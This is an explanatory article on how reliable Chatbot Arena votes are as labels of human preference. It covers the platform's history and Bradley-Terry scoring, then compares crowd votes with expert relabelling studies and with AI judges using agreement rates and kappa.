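# How reliable are chatbot arena votes as labels of human preference?

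## What is an arena vote, and what would make it a reliable label?

A chatbot arena is a public website where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed AI models, reads both answers and votes for the better one. The operator uses the votes to rank the models. Researchers also use them to check model judges, which are AI models that pick the better of two answers, and developers use them to train new chatbots. In each case, the vote is a label, a recorded verdict that one answer beats another. How reliable the label is depends on how it was produced and what people take it to measure.

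The largest arena is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened in April 2023. It has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, but much of the research on arena votes uses data from its early years, when it was still called Chatbot Arena.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

A visitor to the site might want to explain to her ten-year-old why the sky is blue. She types the question in her own words, since the site offers no preset prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, defends this choice as a way to collect varied questions from real use. Two answers appear side by side, labelled A and B, and she can choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". If she can't decide, she can put follow-up questions to both models and vote later, though few visitors go on for long (conversations in the January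 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns). The site shows the models' names only after she votes, then draws new models for her next prompt.

A battle consists of the prompt, the two answers and the user's vote, if there is one. A vote for A or B is a decisive vote.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings. A model can still reveal its identity by naming its maker in an answer, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

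The site gives voters no training or rubric. The guidance in Arena's *How It Works* amounts to choosing the answer that "best fits your needs". Chiang and colleagues ask for a comparison instead of a score because they thought it too hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scale. Voters are also unpaid. LMArena, introducing the site to newcomers in June 2025, argued that this makes the votes better because they come from genuine interest, and added, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" The argument is partly reasonable, because being unpaid removes the incentive to rush through battles for money. But it doesn't give voters any particular reason to check whether an answer is true, and nothing in the interface prompts them to.

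Since May 2026, some votes have come from direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. The resulting votes now count. They are all decisive, because the site discards the battle if the visitor skips the vote. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. It now corrects for both biases when it computes the scores for text models. Most published studies of vote quality predate the change, so their findings may not apply to these votes.

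### The platform and its public data

Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, an academic research group. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* reports about 53,000 votes after three months. By January 2024 there were around 240,000 from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the votes were in English conversations. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes and ranked 427 models (Arena, 2026). The 82 million votes that Arena announced in June 2026 cover the whole platform, which also runs leaderboards for images, video and code.

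The project moved to its own site in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists more independence as one aim. In 2025 its founders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., with venture funding, according to Arena's company profile. The platform took its current name in January 2026 because, Arena explained, it had outgrown the "LM" (language model) in the old one. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the trade report *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The revenue comes from paid evaluations, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put it at $100 million a year. The customers include developers whose models the company also ranks. That is a good reason for outsiders to be able to check the votes, which requires data, although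 it doesn't show whether any given vote is sound.

Outside studies rely mostly on five public releases. People usually refer to them by their approximate size.

| Release | Where the votes come from | Prompts and answers included? |
|---|---|---|
| 33k | April to June 2023 | Yes |
| 55k | Published in 2024 for a contest in predicting votes | Yes |
| 100k | June to August 2024 | Yes |
| 140k | Published in July 2025 | Yes |
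| 1.8-million battle log | All battles up to August 2024, after cleaning | No: model names, votes, times, languages, and counts of length and formatting |

The company tells researchers in its FAQ that it does not release full conversation logs, but the 33k set contains the full text of both conversations in each battle and an anonymized ID for the voter. With those texts, someone can reread the two answers and judge whether the voter chose well. The big log has no texts, so researchers can use it to study rankings and voting patterns, but it is close to useless for judging an individual vote.

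### From votes to scores

To get from votes to a ranking, the platform fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each AI model gets one number, its score, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. The formula depends only on the difference between them, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with powers of $e$ instead of 10. The version above uses the Elo scale, also used in chess, on which a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds.

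On the November 2026 leaderboard Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A gap of 7 points gives a win rate of 51%, so voters who saw both would be nearly as likely to pick the second-placed model as the first. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, had 1,305. That gap of 222 points gives 78%. Even here, with hundreds of places between them, the formula has the weaker model winning more than one battle in five. (Published scores can also carry a correction for length and formatting, known as style control, so these predicted rates need not match the raw share of wins.)

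The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The site shows some pairs far more often than others because closely matched models need more votes to separate. Chiang and colleagues compensate by giving less weight to each vote from a frequently shown pair. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The platform's original ranking code treated "both are bad" the same way, so two excellent answers and two useless ones affected the scores in the same way.

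Until December 2023 the site instead used online Elo scores, which adjust both models' scores slightly after every battle. LMSYS reported in its *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) that the switch to Bradley-Terry made the ratings significantly more stable. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that an online score adapts when the character of the votes changes but never converges, while a score fitted to all the votes at once converges to the true value if a fixed true value exists.

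Giving each model a single score also assumes that voters' preferences put the models in a consistent order. Voters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because the three models are good at different things, and no set of scores can express that. Chiang and colleagues point out that their margins of error stay valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. But the margins then measure uncertainty about the best-fitting score, not whether a single score is a fair summary of the model.

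### A good ranking from bad labels

Label reliability is how well a single vote indicates which answer is better by a stated standard. Ranking reliability is how accurate and stable a ranking of models computed from many votes is. Either can be high while the other is low.

Suppose model X gives the better answer in 60% of its battles with model Y, and voters press the wrong button 30% of the time, at random. X then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the votes. Three in ten labels are wrong, which makes them very poor training data, but X still comes out ahead once there are enough votes. About 600 direct battles would be enough to tell 54% from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level. However, the errors shrink the measured gap between the models from 70 Elo points to 28.

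That result depends on the mistakes being random. If voters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of content, and Y writes longer answers, Y can rank first. Collecting more votes would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A ranking can also be uncertain when voters choose carefully. Telling a 51% win rate from an even split takes roughly 9,600 direct battles, or somewhat fewer when battles against third models are counted too. On the November 2026 board, the models in fifth to tenth place were within six points of each other, a smaller gap than a 51% win rate implies. Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty by publishing a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, and the worst rank comes from the opposite calculation. The company treats two models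 as tied if their spreads overlap. A narrow spread means that more votes of the same kind would probably leave the model's rank unchanged, but it doesn't measure whether the voters chose well.

### Measuring agreement

Testing a label requires a second verdict on the same battle. The site collects only one, from the person who wrote the prompt, so researchers can't tell from the vote log alone whether another visitor would have agreed. They have to get the second verdict afterwards, as Chiang and colleagues did when they had experts relabel a sample of battles.

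The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of battles on which two judges give the same verdict. This rate can be high by chance alone. Suppose two judges see the same 100 battles between a strong model and a weak one, and each picks the strong model 90 times without regard to the answers. By chance, they will agree on about 82 battles: 81 where both pick the strong model and one where both pick the weak one. Despite the 82% agreement rate, their votes tell us nothing about which individual answers were better.

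Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would give. Zero means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. For the two judges above, $p_e$ is 0.82, so kappa is 0. If they agreed on 90 battles instead, kappa would be 0.44. And if the two models were evenly matched, so that each judge picked each model half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64.

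Kappa doesn't fully solve this problem, because its value depends on how the study records the verdicts. Arenas place models on the left or right at random. If a study records "left" and "right" where the example recorded "strong" and "weak", each judge's verdicts split about evenly, chance agreement drops to 50%, and the two judges who ignored the answers get a kappa of 0.64 just by favoring the strong model. A study that mixes many lopsided pairs can therefore report a fairly high kappa that is only weak evidence of agreement on close calls.

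The same caution applies to one of the earliest agreement rates in the field. Alongside the 33k set, LMSYS released 3,300 votes, mostly by graduate students with expertise in the subject, and reported that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The answers came from six models ranging from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many of the pairs must have had an easy winner. Leaving out ties also usually raises a study's agreement rate, because it removes many of the hardest battles.

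### Reliable by what standard?

Measuring an agreement rate also requires choosing a second judge, which means deciding what the vote is supposed to get right. There are at least four options: the voter's own taste, other users' taste, expert judgement, and factual correctness.

Suppose the visitor with the ten-year-old sees two answers. Answer A is a charming story in which the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Answer B explains, rather drily, that air scatters blue light more than red. She votes for A. By her own taste, the label is probably right, since she wanted something her child would enjoy and A looked like it. It could still be wrong by that standard if she hit the wrong button or stopped reading B after one line, which we could check by showing her the same pair again. By the standard of factual correctness, the label is wrong, because the sky does not get its color from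 the sea. A physicist would also pick B. A primary school teacher probably would too, but might find neither answer fit for a child, so expert judgement and correctness are slightly different standards. Experts can also prefer one of two correct answers, and they can judge a poem, where there is no fact to check.

Other users' taste is the least obvious of the four. Suppose 70% of visitors prefer A, 30% prefer B, and all of them vote according to their preference. Two visitors picked at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So even a vote that perfectly records one visitor's taste is a poor guide to another's. Low agreement between voters is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because it may come from differences in taste that more careful voting wouldn't remove.

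The platform's aims mostly match the first two standards. LMArena wrote in 2025 that the leaderboard should show which models "people genuinely prefer". But Chiang and colleagues had earlier offered agreement with expert raters, the third standard, as evidence that the votes are credible. People who use the votes have their own standards. A developer might use them to train a reward model, which learns to score answers and is then used to train a chatbot. That developer needs each vote to predict what other users will like. A hospital that picks a chatbot from the top of the leaderboard is relying on the votes to track medical accuracy, which voters were never asked to judge.

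## How often do crowd votes match expert judgement?

The main evidence that Chatbot Arena votes match expert judgement is a small test in LMSYS's 2024 paper introducing the platform to researchers. Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, faced one of two weaker models, either Meta's small open model Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. They apparently drew 160 battles for each pair. Graduate students at UC Berkeley then judged the same answers blind, with instructions to check facts using a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle on average.

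The original voters agreed with the experts on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

### Correcting for lopsided pairs

However, these battles were easy to call because GPT-4-Turbo won between 76% and 89% of them, depending on the judge. Always picking GPT-4-Turbo, without reading either answer, would have matched Expert 1 on 89.4% of the Llama battles, compared with 72.8% for the voters. In all four comparisons with an expert, this rule agreed with the expert more often than the voters did. On the GPT-3.5 pair, it also agreed with Expert 2 more often than Expert 1 did.

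Chiang and colleagues didn't report Cohen's kappa, but their win rates and agreement rates are enough to estimate it. Voters picked GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the Llama battles and Expert 1 picked it in 89.4%, so chance alone would make them agree on

$$p_e = 0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 = 0.746$$

That is slightly more than the observed 0.728, so kappa is slightly below zero. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

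| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
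| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

Counting upsets, the battles that a judge gave to the weaker model, may make this clearer. An upset vote carries information about the particular answers, whereas a vote for GPT-4-Turbo adds little to what anyone would have guessed from the models' names. Voters picked Llama in about 30 of the 160 battles and Expert 1 picked it in about 17, but they both picked it in only about 2. Expert 2 picked Llama in about 21, including 8 of the voters' upsets and 11 of Expert 1's.

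The results for the GPT-3.5 battles are more favourable to the voters. Expert 2 preferred GPT-3.5 in about 17 of these battles. The voters had also chosen GPT-3.5 in 14 of those 17, while Expert 1 had chosen it in only 6. So for this pair of models, the voters' choices were a better guide to Expert 2's judgement than Expert 1's were.

Chiang and colleagues say that voters agree with experts 5 to 10 points less often than experts agree with each other. That is about right as an average over both pairs, but the gap is roughly 14 points on the Llama pair and 1 point on the GPT-3.5 pair.

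### How firm the kappas are

These kappas are approximate, mainly because Chiang and colleagues don't state how they handled ties. The win rates all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 160, as they would without ties. But none of the three human agreement rates on the Llama pair corresponds to a whole number out of 160, so these rates may exclude some battles or give partial credit for ties.

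Ties could affect kappa quite a bit. Suppose every judge called one Llama battle in eight a tie, and the win rates count a tie as half a win. With three possible verdicts, judges would agree by chance less often. Kappa would then be about 0.24 for voters with Expert 1, 0.40 for voters with Expert 2, and 0.67 between the experts. Voters' agreement with the experts looks better on that assumption, but it is still well below the experts' agreement with each other.

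The sample is also small, at 160 battles, so the margin of error is about six or seven points on the voters' agreement rates and between 0.2 and 0.3 on their kappas. The difference between 0.16 and 0.42 on the GPT-3.5 pair could be partly luck, and the −0.07 is not evidence that voters and Expert 1 disagreed more often than chance would produce.

In both pairs of models, voters and experts preferred the same model overall, and the experts preferred it more strongly. It is much less clear whether a single vote matched an expert's view of the same two answers, and on the Llama pair the match looks poor.

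### Mistakes or different tastes?

Chiang and colleagues explain the two kinds of disagreement differently. They attribute disagreements between experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer. In one example, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option followed by two paragraphs of explanation. Someone filling in a worksheet might prefer the bare answer, while someone revising for an exam might prefer the explanation. In another example, a user asked what startup founders need for a "product mindset", and both models produced similar lists.

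Chiang and colleagues attribute the extra disagreement between voters and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is plausible, since the experts had search engines and were told to use them. But the paper doesn't count those errors, and differences of taste could also explain some of the gap. The experts had to guess what each voter wanted the prompt for. Arena also asks voters to choose the answer that best fits their needs, while the experts were told to check facts, so a voter could follow the site's instructions and still disagree with an expert.

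The published test did not record whether the winning answer in each disagreement contained a false claim, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Its post describes voters who skim for two seconds and favor long responses, bold text and emojis.

One question was about a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. The answer that won the vote placed the line at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In another vote, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so a baker who swapped one for the other would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan could hold, or about half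 as much as the rectangular pan needed.

Both votes are clearly wrong by the standard of factual correctness, and a non-expert could catch either mistake in a few minutes by checking the film or using a calculator. The two examples show that such votes occur, but they can't indicate how common such votes are, because Surge AI picked them as emblematic.

Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because the company published no protocol. It doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, which models were involved, who the reviewers were, whether they knew the original vote, or how it handled answers they thought were equally good. Ties could change the result a great deal. If the reviewers called a quarter of the battles ties and the voters had picked a winner in all of those, ties would account for 25 of the 52 percentage points, and the reviewers would have agreed with 64% of the remaining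 votes.

If Surge AI's reviewers always picked a winner, their 48% agreement is about what coin flips would produce. That wouldn't necessarily contradict the founding study's 72.8%. Two judges whose verdicts are unrelated will agree about half the time when the models are evenly matched, and about three quarters of the time on a pair as lopsided as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama. Both figures could therefore correspond to a kappa near zero, meaning almost no agreement beyond chance.

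The post's heading, "52% Wrong", overstates the audit, which can only show disagreement. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to prefer that reading. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a market research profile of Arena, lists the firm among the sellers of human data for training AI models, and free votes from the public compete with that product. This doesn't make the number false, but it gives Surge AI more reason to publish its 500 verdicts, since nobody can check the claim without them.

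### What the platform has published since

LMArena had already argued the opposite in June 2025, when it defended unpaid votes and described some of its voters as experts "you can't hire through labeling firms". It gave no agreement rates to support this. Arena's list of research posts, which runs to November 2026, includes neither a reply to Surge AI nor a repeat of the 2024 relabelling.

In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow, and it introduced an optional ranking that gives accuracy some weight. But Arena didn't ask experts to rejudge the votes. AI search agents do the fact-checking, so the checks measure correctness rather than expert judgement as a whole.

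In November 2025 the platform launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. It compares models on those prompts and does not audit crowd votes against expert judgement. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly level on general prompts, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts they had 1,545 and 1,440, a 105-point gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 65% for Claude.

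LMArena attributes experts' preference for Claude to their higher standards. That may be right, but the experts also judged different prompts. Claude may be better at hard questions, in which case ordinary voters might also have favored it on those prompts. Distinguishing these explanations would require experts and ordinary voters to judge the same answers.

An outside team could test this fairly easily by giving experts battles between closely matched models from the public 140k release. About 450 battles would be enough to estimate an agreement rate near 75% to within four percentage points. The results would be most useful if the team published every verdict, including ties.

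### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes a larger comparison of crowd and expert judgements, using data from outside the arenas. It analyzes MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The crowdworkers were hired annotators who hadn't written the prompts, so they are only a rough stand-in for arena voters.

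Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. In most of these disagreements, one group called a tie and the other named a winner. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs.

Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because pairs on which everyone in a group agrees are probably easier than the rest. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all the pairs. Because an arena vote comes from one person, there is a limit to how well even a careful voter could match one expert on material like this.

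Jha also examined the expert votes that LMSYS released alongside the 33k set, which allow a comparison between two well-qualified groups, the people who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited. Each group was unanimous on 246 comparisons. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of these and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, which is close to the reversal rate between crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref. The tasks and models differ, so this is only suggestive, but some of the apparent mismatch between crowds and experts may be disagreement that any two groups of people would show.

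### Why agreement rates from different studies don't compare

The choices made in each study can change its result by more than these numbers differ from each other, so comparing them may not reveal a typical rate.

Ties probably distort these comparisons the most. In MultiPref, the share of pairs on which the crowd and the experts named opposite winners depends heavily on how Jha counted splits between two people in a group. It is 2.5% if every split counts as a tie, and 29.8% if a split between A and B goes to A, with nothing else changed. The 2.5% and the 9.2% above describe the same roughly 265 pairs, but the 2.5% is a share of the whole dataset and the 9.2% is a share of the unanimous pairs.

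A small test in *BrowserArena* (2025), an arena for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, shows how much ties can affect an arena result. New judges looked at 25 tasks, and their majority verdict matched the original vote on 63.2%. With ties removed and a choice forced between the two agents, the match rose to 100%, and agreement among the new judges rose from 57.6% to 83%.

How closely matched the models are also affects agreement, and kappa doesn't fully remove this effect. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), an arena for programming tasks, one expert agreed with 80.4% of the original votes, and the kappa was 0.61. In the founding study, 83.1% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.42. *BigCodeArena* drew its test conversations from across the arena instead of from one lopsided pair of models, which lowers chance agreement. Mixing pairs can also inflate kappa if a study records verdicts as left and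 right, as in the earlier example of two inattentive judges.

In MultiPref, Jha found that the crowd and the experts disagreed on about half of the pairs, whether the models were closely matched or far apart. However, the six models' overall win rates spanned only about 20 points, so we can't tell from these data whether the same is true of contests as uneven as GPT-4-Turbo against Llama.

Agreement rates can rise or fall when judges spend more time and effort. The Berkeley students averaged three to five minutes and used search engines. The programmers in the coding test had up to ten minutes and ran the code. More checking turns up errors that a hurried voter missed, which lowers agreement with the vote. But it can raise agreement between two experts, since both are more likely to find the same error.

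Some tasks also need less checking than others. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports good agreement between expert raters and recruited participants who compared animations of moving human figures made of dots. Most people can see whether a pattern of dots walks like a person, so this result is weak evidence of how well voters would match experts on a question about tax law.

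Studies may also ask their experts different questions. In *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, reviewers assessed whether each vote was reasonable and judged only 9.0% incorrect. They considered another 17.3% defensible but thought a different vote would have been defensible too. Experts who picked winners independently would presumably have disagreed with some of that 17.3%.

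"Expert" can mean different things. Chiang and colleagues describe their experts only as Berkeley graduate students and don't claim that they knew the subject of each prompt, so the test may compare quick readers with careful readers more than laypeople with specialists. The crowd isn't purely lay either. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with the platform's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, gives the share of users who work in software as 25%. On a coding prompt, such a voter may know more than the "expert" who checks the vote.

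An expert's judgement also depends on how closely their field matches the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that when experts saw a model's verdict and reasoning on points where they had disagreed with it, those whose field was only near the topic deferred to the model more often than those who knew the exact question. Deep expertise doesn't guarantee agreement when quality is partly a matter of judgement. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), specialists who compared AI-generated research ideas agreed with each other on overall quality in only 56.8% of cases, with ties counted as half votes. A crowd that matched one of those specialists 57% of the time would therefore be doing as well as a second specialist, though the same rate would be very poor on the cake pan question.

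## How often do crowd votes match AI judges?

Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers more often compare arena votes with the verdicts of AI judges. LMSYS used both experts and an AI judge in its 2024 relabelling test. GPT-4 judged the same battles as the Berkeley students. It agreed with the voters on 75.6% of battles for each of the two pairs of models, and with the students on 76.3% to 81.0%.

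GPT-4 also picked GPT-4-Turbo in about 79% of the battles, so chance accounts for much of this agreement. Kappa, calculated as before, is 0.24 between GPT-4 and the voters on the Llama pair and 0.29 on the GPT-3.5 pair. Between GPT-4 and the experts, it ranges from 0.23 to 0.30. GPT-4's agreement beyond chance was therefore about the same with both groups, and fairly low.

### GPT-4 and the MT-bench annotators

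The 3,300 expert votes that LMSYS released alongside the 33k set come from a larger comparison by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The 58 annotators compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of a test called MT-bench. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. They also ran GPT-4 and two weaker judges on about 3,000 arena votes from 2023. (The MT-bench figures below are for the first answer in each conversation.)

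| Judges compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and MT-bench annotators | 66% | 85% |
| Two MT-bench annotators | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and arena voters | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and arena voters | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and arena voters | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The figures without ties cover only the battles where both the AI judge and the arena voter picked a winner. These made up 63% of the sample for GPT-4 and 51% for GPT-3.5. A judge that often fails to reach a consistent verdict can still score well on the remaining battles, which is why the three judges' scores are much closer in the last column than in the one before it.

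Pairs of models with unequal ability also raised the agreement rates. GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time on the most closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time on the least closely matched. The 70% figure is probably the better guide to battles at the top of today's leaderboard.

GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen even if it judged no better than they did. In the earlier example where 70% of visitors prefer answer A, two visitors agree 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks A agrees with 70% of them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a subjective task with 288 paid participants. Pairs of participants agreed 56.0% of the time, and a model judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time.

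### Predicting newer votes

Frick and colleagues (2024) tested judges on harder battles in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using 16,038 arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. They left out battles the voter called a tie, then checked how often model judges and reward models picked the voter's choice. They also used Spearman correlation to compare the resulting rankings of the 20 models with the voters' ranking. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

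| Predictor | Decisive votes matched | Correlation with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Several model judges combined | 68.6% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, the best single judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Always picking the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The last two rows fit the earlier point that random errors mostly cancel out in a ranking, while a consistent bias doesn't. The Skywork model matched individual votes barely more often than chance but put the 20 models in nearly the right order. The length rule matched more votes but produced a much worse ranking.

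Agreement fell from 87% in 2023 to 68% in 2024, which could have happened without the judges getting worse. The models compared in 2024 were closer in quality, and Frick and colleagues excluded only the voters' ties, so being undecided raised a judge's agreement rate less.

More recent work has raised the match rate a little. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran three AI judges on 4,676 battles from the 100k release, each with five wordings of the instructions. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, one judge with one wording matched 67.0% of decisive votes, and averaging the scores from all fifteen combinations raised this to 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, averaging raised the rate less, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

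All of these newer figures exclude ties, and including them would probably lower the figures a good deal. The votes are also getting old. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses the 16,038 votes from 2024 as a test. *DSArena* (2026) compares current judges with current voters, but only on data-analysis tasks. It is therefore uncertain how well today's judges would predict votes on ordinary prompts answered by today's models.

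### Why a perfect judge would still miss some votes

Suppose AI judges' agreement with decisive votes levels off at 70%. The judges may be missing differences that voters see. The votes may be noisy because people hurry or press the wrong button. Or voters may have different tastes, in which case no single verdict can match them all. Even a judge that always identified the better answer would match only 70% of the votes if the other 30% were mistakes or sincere preferences for the other answer.

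A single vote per battle can't separate these explanations, but repeated votes could. In the simplest version of each case, where the explanation accounts for the whole gap, the results would be:

| Why judges stop at 70% | Two voters agree | One voter, asked twice, agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judges | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy votes | 58% | 58% |
| Differing tastes | 58% | 100% |

Real votes will be a mixture, but agreement between voters would still put limits on how well any judge could do. If two randomly chosen voters agree on a share $a$ of decisive battles, the largest share of votes that a judge could match, $c$, satisfies

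$$a \le c \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two voters agree 70% of the time, the highest rate at which an AI judge could match individual votes is between 70% and 82%. This ceiling is lowest when voters are unanimous on some battles and evenly split on the rest, and highest when they split in the same proportion on every battle. A judge that matches 72% of votes might therefore have almost no room to improve, or it might have about ten points.

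The argument also works in reverse. Apart from luck, no judge can beat the ceiling, so Messing's 72.5% is evidence about the votes. On the battles where the averaged judges named a winner, at least about 72% of votes must have gone to the answer that most such voters would choose. Slips and minority tastes together can account for at most about 28%. (The majority could still be wrong about the facts.)

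### Which explanation fits best?

Weak judges explain part of the disagreement. Messing gained 5.5 points by averaging several verdicts, which doesn't change the votes, so the gain must have come from reducing the judges' inconsistency. Frick and colleagues also tested judges on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where neither careless voters nor differing tastes can affect the label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 68% of the time, about the same as its 67.3% agreement with arena votes. But the questions came from hard tests of mathematics, science and coding, so this result doesn't show how much of its disagreement with voters on ordinary prompts was due to its own mistakes.

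Stronger judges still do not fully match crowd votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 2023 arena votes in which one of the answers came from Alpaca-13B, a weak early model. It compares counting a limited number of human votes directly with using them to correct a judge's errors. The judge would be worth using only if it matched about 85% of the votes for Alpaca and 85% of the votes against it, or some similar combination. None of the seven met this standard, although the stronger ones came closer.

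Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have often misjudged which of two 2023 answers was better, so noise and taste seem more likely explanations for most of its remaining disagreements. GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker judge, did meet the threshold on human preferences from another dataset, AlpacaEval. That suggests arena votes are unusually hard to predict, but the AlpacaEval comparisons may have been easier.

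People are also willing to change some of their verdicts. When MT-bench annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, while others may just have found a fluent explanation persuasive.

### Getting several votes on the same battle

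The public releases can't answer this question because they contain hardly any repeated judgements. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) reports that the 33k set yields 32,980 comparisons, each on a separate prompt. For the same reason, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which examines how arena voters treat closely related models, can't separate the effect of similar answers from differences between voters.

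In *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of battles over prompts with images, three experts judged each of 100 battles. They agreed with each other 77% of the time when ties were excluded and 59% when they were included, while users agreed with the experts 72% and 56% of the time. By the formula above, even an ideal judge could match only 77% to 87% of individual experts' non-tie verdicts, so the users' 72% is 5 to 15 points below the best possible score.

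A similar study of text battles wouldn't need to be large. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes leaving out one human annotator at a time and checking whether the model or that person is closer to the others. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. To learn about taste as well, the arena could ask some of the original voters to judge their own battles again after a few weeks, when they had forgotten their first choice. Other visitors can't fully replace them, since they don't know what the prompt writer wanted.

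Even this design would miss mistakes that voters share. If most people believe the same confident falsehood, they will agree with each other and vote the same way again, so someone would also have to check the answers for accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a model judge to score the factual accuracy of answers from arena battles. This is an inexpensive way to start, but it reintroduces the judge's own errors.

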